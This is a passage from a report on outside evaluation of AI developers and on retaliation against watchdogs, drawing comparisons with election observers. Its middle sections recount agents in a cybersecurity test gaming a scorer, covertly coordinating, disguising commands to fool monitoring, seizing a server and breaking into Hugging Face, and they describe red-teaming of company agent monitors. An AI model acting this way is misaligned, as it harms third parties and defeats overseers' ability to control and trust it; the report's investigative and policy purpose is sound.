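The chatbot studies before the US midterms used the first two levels, which are open to anyone with an account. According to Charnock and colleagues, most third-party evaluation of frontier models has meant testing a version of the model through a developer interface. METR, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on 26 June 2026. About two weeks later, copies of that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they made up only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Nearly all the others ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues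 that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Access to internals can include versions of a model that the developer saved during training. These can reveal a bad tendency that grows during training and then disappears from view. While OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the final version could not have seen that increase.

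Developers have reasons to be careful with this level of access. If an evaluator works remotely, anyone who steals its credentials might be able to copy the weights or remove the model's safeguards. METR reported two security incidents of its own in August 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and later systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

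Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments can be safer than remote ones, because evaluators work on company laptops in company offices and sensitive files can stay there. Evaluators can also compare sources. If a company reports that its monitor catches 90 per cent of misbehaviour, evaluators can attack the monitor themselves, read the logs of past alerts and ask reviewers how they handle them.

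Developers may still worry that a court could demand the evaluators' notes. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the company about such a demand, but they can't override a court order.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks red-teaming, or trying to defeat, part of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. According to METR's *Updates* page, the staff member found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours.

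An outside tester with an ordinary account could not have done this work, because the monitoring covers activity inside the company. But one person could examine only part of the system. METR's account does not mention checking whether Anthropic's staff act on the monitor's warnings quickly enough to prevent harm, or any procedure to follow if Anthropic had declined to fix a weakness.

Findings like these also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their agents and the software that monitors them. METR had only tentative plans for a follow-up visit. In October, it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring and also found new weaknesses.

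### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Redwood and METR had already been inside OpenAI that summer because of an incident that began with a test called ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. In each problem, an AI agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments, but let them download software through a shared internal server.

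According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another on that server. On 26 May an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with internet access that the agents should not have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The people on call advised that the run could continue. The server failed late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July.

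By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet. They found Hugging Face users' passwords and access keys exposed online, and by 13 July had broken into the company's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

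### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood investigate the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days in the company's offices but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

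About 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data for any problem without solving it. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had reached in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on this transcript check.

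Agents with impossible problems had the strongest reason to cheat, and one of them came to coordinate hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own attempts. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack soon joined it, although their reasoning showed they knew it was unethical and outside their task.

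OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. Those dates excluded the May notes and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The questions covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. The investigators could not examine whether the episode was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The questions also did not cover the on-call decision of 27 June, although it fell within the dates.

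The investigators also could not query the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody could therefore rerun the test with one condition changed, such as making every problem solvable, to see whether the agents would still cheat.

OpenAI supplied the data, so the investigators had to check whether it was complete. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received an overlapping set of 1,196, which OpenAI had found with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. They tested this larger set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that agents in the set had written well over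 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The record of the board itself was less certain, because by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the server to alter messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so but could not rule it out.

Another problem was that agents had disguised commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. Every case the investigators found was a small test, easy to recognise. More skilful disguises would be harder to find, so the true share may be higher.

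Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit, and received more than a thousand pages of analysis. One copy missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

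GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor's servers.

### Was it worth accepting the terms?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except the agreed description of the scope and terms. It allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had included more than a hundred. METR also edited structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a statement at the top of the public report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted.

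Critics objected that a company gets credit for an independent investigation without undergoing one if it sets the dates, questions and redactions and can decline to invite the same people back. METR acknowledged, as it had in its Frontier Risk Report, that concern for its relationships with companies had affected its judgement calls, but it stood by its conclusions. It also did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and it considered OpenAI's willingness to share raw transcripts a strong precedent.

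OpenAI presents the visit as one part of a larger inquiry. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and its report covers much of what METR had no mandate to examine, including the missed warnings. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so readers have to take more of it on trust. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt the company had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's account.

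Hugging Face's account is also valuable because OpenAI had no power to redact it. Hugging Face wrote it from its own systems and published it four weeks before OpenAI's, much as a party agent keeps a separate copy of a polling station's result. The account can't show the AI agents' reasoning, however.

The restrictions weaken some conclusions more than others. The account of what the agents did draws on raw records and is unflattering to OpenAI, but the public has little except OpenAI's word on why the company failed to stop them. ODIHR would probably have refused terms like these. However, people notice when ODIHR stays away from an election, and few would have noticed if METR had declined OpenAI's invitation. Until refusals have consequences for developers, accepting limited access and publishing the limits seems the better choice, though evaluators who always accept give companies no reason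 to offer more.

### Promises of permanent access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access too. Amodei also proposed that companies could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. A company could stretch "commercially sensitive" to cover an embarrassing failure rate, since publishing it might drive customers away.

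The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose what access they had and have no other significant business with the company. It also asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The terms of the OpenAI investigation did not meet the condition on editorial control because they gave the company wide freedom to redact.

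Charnock and colleagues, whose study was led by the research organisation GovAI, published more detailed recommendations in the same month:

- Evaluators should at least examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models remain aligned with their developers' intentions throughout training and use.
- They should have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and the company should explain any refusal.
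- The assessment should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months.
- The company should say publicly which recommendations it will follow, by when, and why it rejects the others.
- Evaluators should be able to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body.

Continuous access would let evaluators see whether a repair still works after the company changes its software. It would also save time after an incident. METR and Redwood began work at OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed the attack, whereas an embedded team would already have known the systems and had its contracts in place. The main constraint is staffing, since a team that stays at one company can't visit another.

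In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

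OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz and OpenAI could both be right, because the accord may ask for less than Altman offered.

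Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even permanent access would not make METR a real check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. These are good reasons not to call METR a regulator, but they don't show that its reports will be wrong. Six people with company laptops will also see far more than anyone outside. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns more narrowly that embedded work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build.

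Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. In the United States, examiners are permanently present at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The companies can't remove them because they are there by law.

### Access that does not depend on consent

Some laws now require outside scrutiny of AI developers, though none gives a watchdog the right to inspect a developer uninvited. The closest is Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit whether they comply with the law. Its requirements include publishing a safety framework that explains how the company uses outside evaluators. The company chooses the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing, and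 could pass by faithfully following a weak framework, but it can't cancel the audit if it expects a bad result.

The European Union relies on a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole European market. There are exceptions, such as when a company searches properly but can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show it by other means.

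The AI Act itself goes further than the code. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. The experts would work for the Commission, so an independent watchdog can't use this power on its own initiative, but it could publish evidence that gives the Commission a reason to act.

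The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, study publicly available data to investigate systemic risks such as threats to elections. This requirement does not cover AI developers as such. It lets social media monitors demand some of the access that television monitors get by receiving broadcasts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing this kind of research.

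Researchers affiliated with a research organisation can also apply to a national regulator for data that isn't public. The regulator checks their independence, funding and security, then sends the request to the platform. The platform may ask for changes if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it has to propose an alternative. The regulator makes the decision, so a platform can't reject researchers because it disliked their earlier findings.

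This right applies to AI systems only where they form part of a covered service, such as the AI summaries in a large search engine, or where the Commission designates a chatbot's search function as a search engine. It doesn't cover unreleased models or the agents that developers use internally. Where it applies, researchers could ask for anonymised records of the questions people type about voting and sample from them at random instead of writing their own questions.

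## What retaliation do watchdogs face, and what protects them?

Under the Digital Services Act, researchers request platform data through a regulator. Most watchdogs have no such intermediary. The people they criticise can punish them directly, or persuade a court, police force or ministry to do it. Governments can imprison watchdogs or bar them from the country. Large companies can sue them and have far more money to spend on the case. An AI developer can also close the accounts outsiders use to test its models.

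### Prison for citizen observers

According to Reuters' *Russia jails head of independent election watchdog for five years* (2025), Golos was Russia's only independent election watchdog. Police arrested its co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants, in August 2023. In May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced him to five years in a penal colony for organising the activities of an "undesirable" organisation. Russian officials give that label to foreign groups, and anyone who works with one risks prosecution. The group in this case was the European Network of Election Monitoring Organizations, an alliance of citizen observers, according to The Insider's *A harsh sentence for an innocent man*. Melkonyants pleaded not guilty.

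The court counted each day Melkonyants had spent in custody as a day and a half, so he had already served just over half his term when he was sentenced. But it also barred him from public and civic activity for nine years after his release (Meduza's *Moscow court sentences Russian election monitor Grigory Melkonyants to five years*, 2025). Golos announced in July 2025 that it would close because of the sentence (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian voter rights organisation Golos to shut its doors*, 2025). The Moscow City Court rejected his appeal that December, five months after officials had moved him to Komi, in the north of European Russia (Caucasian Knot's *The appellate court upheld the sentence of Grigory Melkonyants*, 2025).

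The offence in the Golos case was a tie to a network of other observers, so prosecutors did not have to show that Golos had got any result wrong. Yet groups join such networks partly for protection.

Anar Mammadli chairs the Election Monitoring and Democracy Studies Centre, Azerbaijan's last independent election monitoring group. The centre concluded that the February 2024 presidential election lacked real political competition, and the authorities detained Mammadli that April, according to GNDEM, the worldwide network of citizen observers. On 7 September 2026 a Baku court sentenced him to 13 years for currency smuggling, tax evasion, money laundering and other financial offences. The court repeatedly refused to let the defence examine the prosecution's evidence or question key witnesses in open court, according to Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijani election monitor sentenced after unfair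 trial* (2026).

The authorities had first arrested Mammadli in 2013, the year of the presidential election that ODIHR's observers criticised and most other foreign delegations praised. The foreign observers went home, while Mammadli was sentenced to five and a half years on similar charges. He left prison in 2016 after a presidential pardon. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found that the government had detained him to silence and punish him for his election work.

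The motive for the second arrest is less clear, because Mammadli had also helped found a civil society coalition ahead of the November 2024 UN climate conference in Baku. Human Rights House Foundation's *Freedom for Anar Mammadli* describes the detention as retaliation for both his election observation and his international advocacy.

Financial charges suit a government because they let it prosecute election observers without having to defend its elections in court. Citizen groups often depend on foreign grants, so a state that restricts such grants can present ordinary fundraising as smuggling or tax evasion.

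Some observers have faced worse than prison. In October 2019, a week before Mozambique's national elections, police officers shot dead Anastácio Matavel, a civil society leader who had just left a training session for observers.

### Lawsuits and visa bans

Groups that monitor social media have mostly faced lawsuits. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X accused CCDH of breaking its terms of service by collecting posts automatically and of obtaining other data improperly, and it blamed the group's reports for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech. X appealed.

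In November 2023 X also sued Media Matters, which had published screenshots of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X did not deny that the advertisements had appeared there, but complained that Media Matters had set up an account that followed only extremists and large brands, then refreshed the page until the pairings appeared. OpenAI made a similar objection to NPR's test of voting advice. A watchdog that explains in its report what such a test can and cannot show gives opposing lawyers less to attack.

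Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss X's lawsuit against Media Matters in August 2024. X also asked for information about the group's donors. In October 2024 an appeals court suspended an order to hand it over because the request probably went further than the case required. Even so, the defence was expensive. Media Matters laid off about a dozen people in 2024 and had spent around $15 million on legal fees by mid-2025, according to The New York Times.

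The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, then opened its own inquiry into whether groups had organised illegal advertising boycotts, and in May 2025 it demanded documents from Media Matters. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech. In October an appeals court refused to lift the block while the FTC appealed. The evidence included examples of stories about the FTC that Media Matters had decided not to pursue. This is unusually good evidence of self-censorship, because unwritten articles usually leave no record.

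On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers; the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Ahmed, who lived legally in the United States, sued. Two days after the announcement, a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

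A government and a company can separately retaliate against the same watchdog. X sued CCDH for damages and lost in 2024, and the following year the US government tried to keep CCDH's leader out of the country. European groups that test American AI products could face the same risk, though that is an inference from these cases.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, a count that Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* credits to NBC News. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a party to a lawsuit can serve one on people outside the case. OpenAI was defending a suit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, over its plan to convert into a for-profit company. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a report by The Verge, lists the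 San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, among the recipients. The Midas Project, which runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, also received a subpoena.

Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff, had supported some of Musk's arguments in a brief to the court and had worked on SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin says a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

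Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests Encode received. Several concerned Musk, such as whether he had helped to found or fund the group. Others were much broader, covering the name of every funder with amounts and dates, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". California's legislature was still debating the bill at the time. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said complying with the demand he received would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and partner organisation the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

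Handing over such a list could hurt a watchdog more than the cost of compiling it. A watchdog that studies a secretive company needs people inside it to talk, and they may stop if they think a lawyer could obtain their messages.

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was behind its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called subpoenas routine and said that lawyers normally begin with broad wording and negotiate it down. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The groups denied that Musk was behind them.

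Asking about funders is reasonable in itself. Citizen observers promise to be open about their funding, and a critic secretly paid by a competitor would deserve less trust. But OpenAI's explanation does not fit all the requests. Michael Page, a lawyer and former OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, pointed out that Encode's brief already contained funding information. He added that Ekō, The Midas Project and another recipient had filed no brief in the case, and that all the groups he named had publicly criticised Musk. The groups shared an opposition to OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston said he would have answered a question about Musk if anyone had asked.

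Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for twenty years, suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. That is plausible, though Kwon defended the subpoenas after seeing the criticism. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career. Outsiders can't establish OpenAI's motive from the documents, but the recipients had to find lawyers regardless.

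Encode objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon later said that this stage of the case had closed, so the dispute ended without a ruling on Encode's objection. The nearest decision, on other evidence, came in late August 2025, when a magistrate judge told OpenAI to wait before seeking more material about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig (2025), *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Encode's subpoena had asked about both. Musk's suit failed on 18 May 2026, when a jury found that he had filed too late and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

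Johnston said that after the subpoena, insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project because of the news coverage. This is his own account, and insurers seldom explain their decisions fully, but it is plausible because insurers care about how likely a legal bill is, regardless of who deserves to win. A company could therefore make a small critic uninsurable without suing it.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes another possible pressure. The foundation shares all but one of its board members with OpenAI's business, and the subpoenas are among the things that have unsettled other nonprofits. A group that hopes for a grant from the foundation may hesitate to criticise the company, though no source documents a case of this.

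OpenAI mainly subpoenaed campaigners against its restructuring. None of the documents shows the company using a subpoena to punish a group for testing its models or scoring its promises, though two of the recipients also do scoring.

### Closed accounts and forbidden tests

Testers are more likely to lose their accounts. In December 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney closed his account, then closed another he had used to produce more examples. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the episode in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024, and noted that Midjourney had also added wording on intellectual property to its terms.

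In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that hides most of its reasoning from users. OpenAI emailed people who tried to make the model reveal that reasoning, warning that they could lose access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems, complained that the warning hampered safety research. OpenAI had a commercial reason to protect the reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on it, and its warning system may not have been able to distinguish Figueroa from a competitor.

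AI companies' terms often forbid users from bypassing safeguards, which anyone testing a safeguard has to try to do. The rule is sensible, because most people who try to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot are not researchers. But it also lets a company punish a watchdog by enforcing its ordinary terms.

The best-documented case of this kind is Facebook's action against the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that studied political advertising on the platform. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, and in August 2021 it closed the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut off their access to its research tools. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an FTC order. An FTC official replied publicly that the order did not prevent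 exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Facebook's privacy concern had some basis, because the extension might collect material from advertisers and other users who had not volunteered. But outsiders could inspect the extension, and the FTC's reply removed the company's strongest justification. The extension kept working because it ran in the volunteers' own browsers. Chatbot testers lack this protection because every question has to go through the company's servers.

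### Safe harbor and its limits

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspension. Security researchers have had a limited form since 2022, when the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. The policy concerns security, so it does little for someone measuring political bias or wrong voting dates, and it does not stop a company from suing or closing an account.

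*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers who follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. A company would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend their accounts for this work (a technical safe harbor). More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

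The second promise matters more to most testers, who lose accounts more often than they face lawsuits, but it is also harder to design. If a company exempts registered researchers from its filters, it knows which accounts belong to testers and could give them better answers. Ordinary accounts avoid this observer effect. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other outside bodies vet researchers, and giving people whose accounts are closed a proper appeal. An outside body could keep a tester's name secret until the account is closed, then ask the company to reopen it.

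In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for AI researchers from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that many of the obstacles researchers face come from companies' control of their own services, which the exemption would not have changed.

A follow-up paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and offer a safe harbor, and a centre to pass on reports of flaws that affect several developers. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for companies, published a safe harbor that companies can adopt for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to make limited exceptions to its terms.

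These schemes still let the company interpret its own promise. It can decide that a study was not in good faith, and the promise covers only its own systems. Telling the company first and waiting for a repair makes sense when a tester discovers a phrase that unlocks weapons instructions. But if 14 per cent of a chatbot's answers about voting are wrong a month before an election, voters need to know right away. A safe harbor that requires silence until the company has fixed the problem would let it delay the report past election day.

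### Laws against suits meant to silence critics

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) aims to exhaust a critic. California has one of the stronger laws against such suits. A defendant there can ask the court early on to strike out a claim based on public speech, and the plaintiff must then show a real chance of winning. The request normally halts the expensive exchange of documents, and a defendant whose request succeeds recovers legal fees.

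X's two cases show that a watchdog's legal protection depends partly on the court. Breyer used California's anti-SLAPP law to strike out claims against CCDH. X sued Media Matters in a federal court in Texas, where an appeals court had decided in 2019 that the state's own anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal cases. Media Matters therefore could not use that law to seek an early dismissal, and the United States has no federal anti-SLAPP law. The claims against the two groups also differed, so the choice of court does not fully explain the different results.

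The European Union adopted its own directive in 2024 and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into national law. It lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early and make the claimant pay the costs, but it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. Neither law would have helped Mammadli, who faced criminal charges.

A subpoena also falls largely outside these protections, because the recipient is not being sued. Recipients can object that the request is too broad, or that it would expose their private associations, which the US Constitution protects to some extent. Encode did this with free legal help. A group without such help would have to pay someone to read the demand, search its files and write the objection before any judge considered whether the demand was fair.

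### Protection for people inside companies

SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them, and employees who win in court can recover their legal fees. Large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

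The rule on contracts stems from OpenAI's exit agreements. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, refused to sign one that would have stopped him from criticising the company, although staff who refused risked losing valuable shares. After this became public, OpenAI dropped the practice.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a concealed incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but gives less protection to reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53's list of protected routes does not include telling a journalist or an outside watchdog.

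SB 53 would not appear to protect outside evaluators either. For example, the METR staff with employee-like access at Anthropic do not work for the company, so they could report a danger and lose their access without recourse under the law. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of that act. Evaluators embedded in American companies could ask for similar protection in their contracts, so that reporting to a regulator would not breach confidentiality.

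### Insurance and allies

A watchdog with legal insurance can afford a lawyer to fight a weak lawsuit instead of settling. Reporters Shield, which press-freedom organisations launched in 2023, offers member newsrooms this kind of cover against suits over their reporting. AI watchdogs could pool their risk too, but a handful of small groups that all criticise the same few companies would be hard to insure together. One developer could sue several of them at once, or subpoena them, as OpenAI did. They would need to get backing from a foundation or join a larger group of publishers.

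Allies can also help by publicizing retaliation. In 2024, GNDEM condemned Mammadli's detention within days, and in 2026 it condemned his sentence. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) gave him its human rights prize in 2014, while he was in prison. According to PACE, its rapporteur on political prisoners, Azadeh Rojhan, called the new verdict arbitrary the day after it was issued.

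The campaign may have contributed to his pardon in 2016, but it did not prevent the second sentence. By then the Assembly had little left to withhold, since it had refused to seat Azerbaijan's delegation in January 2024. Outside pressure depends on the government wanting something from those who apply it. AI developers may be easier to influence because they need customers, recruits and the goodwill of legislators. OpenAI's own staff criticized it within hours of Calvin's account, whereas nobody inside Azerbaijan's justice system could safely have written what Achiam did.

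### Punishment that leaves no record

A developer can punish an evaluator by no longer inviting it. No AI company has done anything to a watchdog that approaches thirteen years in prison or murder, and losing access is a different kind of threat. Quieter forms of retaliation still deserve attention because they are easy to carry out and hard to prove.

| Punishment | Who can impose it | What it costs them | What evidence remains |
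|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Governments | Foreign criticism, perhaps lost aid | Charges, a trial, a verdict |
| Lawsuit or subpoena | Anyone who can pay lawyers | Fees, bad publicity, a judge's attention | Court papers |
| Closed account | Platforms and AI developers | Almost nothing | A notice, sometimes with a reason |
| No further invitation | AI developers and host governments | Nothing, unless others notice | Often none |

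Suppose a developer lets an evaluator test two out of every three new models, more or less at random. The evaluator publishes a harsh report and is then not given access to the next two releases. Even if the developer's policy had not changed, this would happen one time in nine. Three misses in a row would happen one time in 27. If the developer releases a major model every three months, the evaluator has to wait nine months for evidence that is suggestive at best. The developer can still say that its staff were busy or that it preferred another evaluator's methods, and either may be true.

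Evaluators can feel pressure without anyone threatening them, as METR's concern for its relationships with companies shows. Such pressure is harder to recognize and publicize than the imprisonment of an observer group's leader.

Evaluators could make it easier to see when companies withdraw access by keeping a shared public register of their requests, listing the date, the model, the access requested and the company's answer. One refusal would mean little, but if a dozen organisations used the register, readers could check whether refusals across all of them became more common after critical reports. The safe harbor proposals do not include such a register, and some evaluators would hesitate to list a refusal for fear of causing another. An organisation that never asks for privileged access, such as a university or a press-freedom group, could run the register and publish only the totals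 for each company.

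## What happens after a critical report?

A watchdog that avoids or survives retaliation still needs someone with power to act on its findings. Election observers have tried for decades to write reports that lead to change, and their record is mixed. They have praised voting in elections that courts later annulled, and in Bolivia a mission's disputed claim of fraud contributed to a president's fall.

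### Two reports and a return visit

International missions publish a preliminary statement a day or two after the vote, while journalists are still in the capital and the losing side is deciding what to do. The final report, with the full evidence and recommendations, comes about two months later. According to ACE Project, a mission has grounds to withdraw if the host tries to block either report.

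Following up on a critical election report takes years. When ODIHR reports on a country's next election, it records which earlier recommendations the authorities have carried out, and the European Union sends small missions between elections to ask about progress. The OSCE's member states promised in Istanbul in 1999 to act on ODIHR's recommendations. In *Statement of Patrick Merloe*, Merloe (2006) told a US commission on behalf of NDI that their record of doing so was "inadequate" and that ODIHR should have the authority to go back and check.

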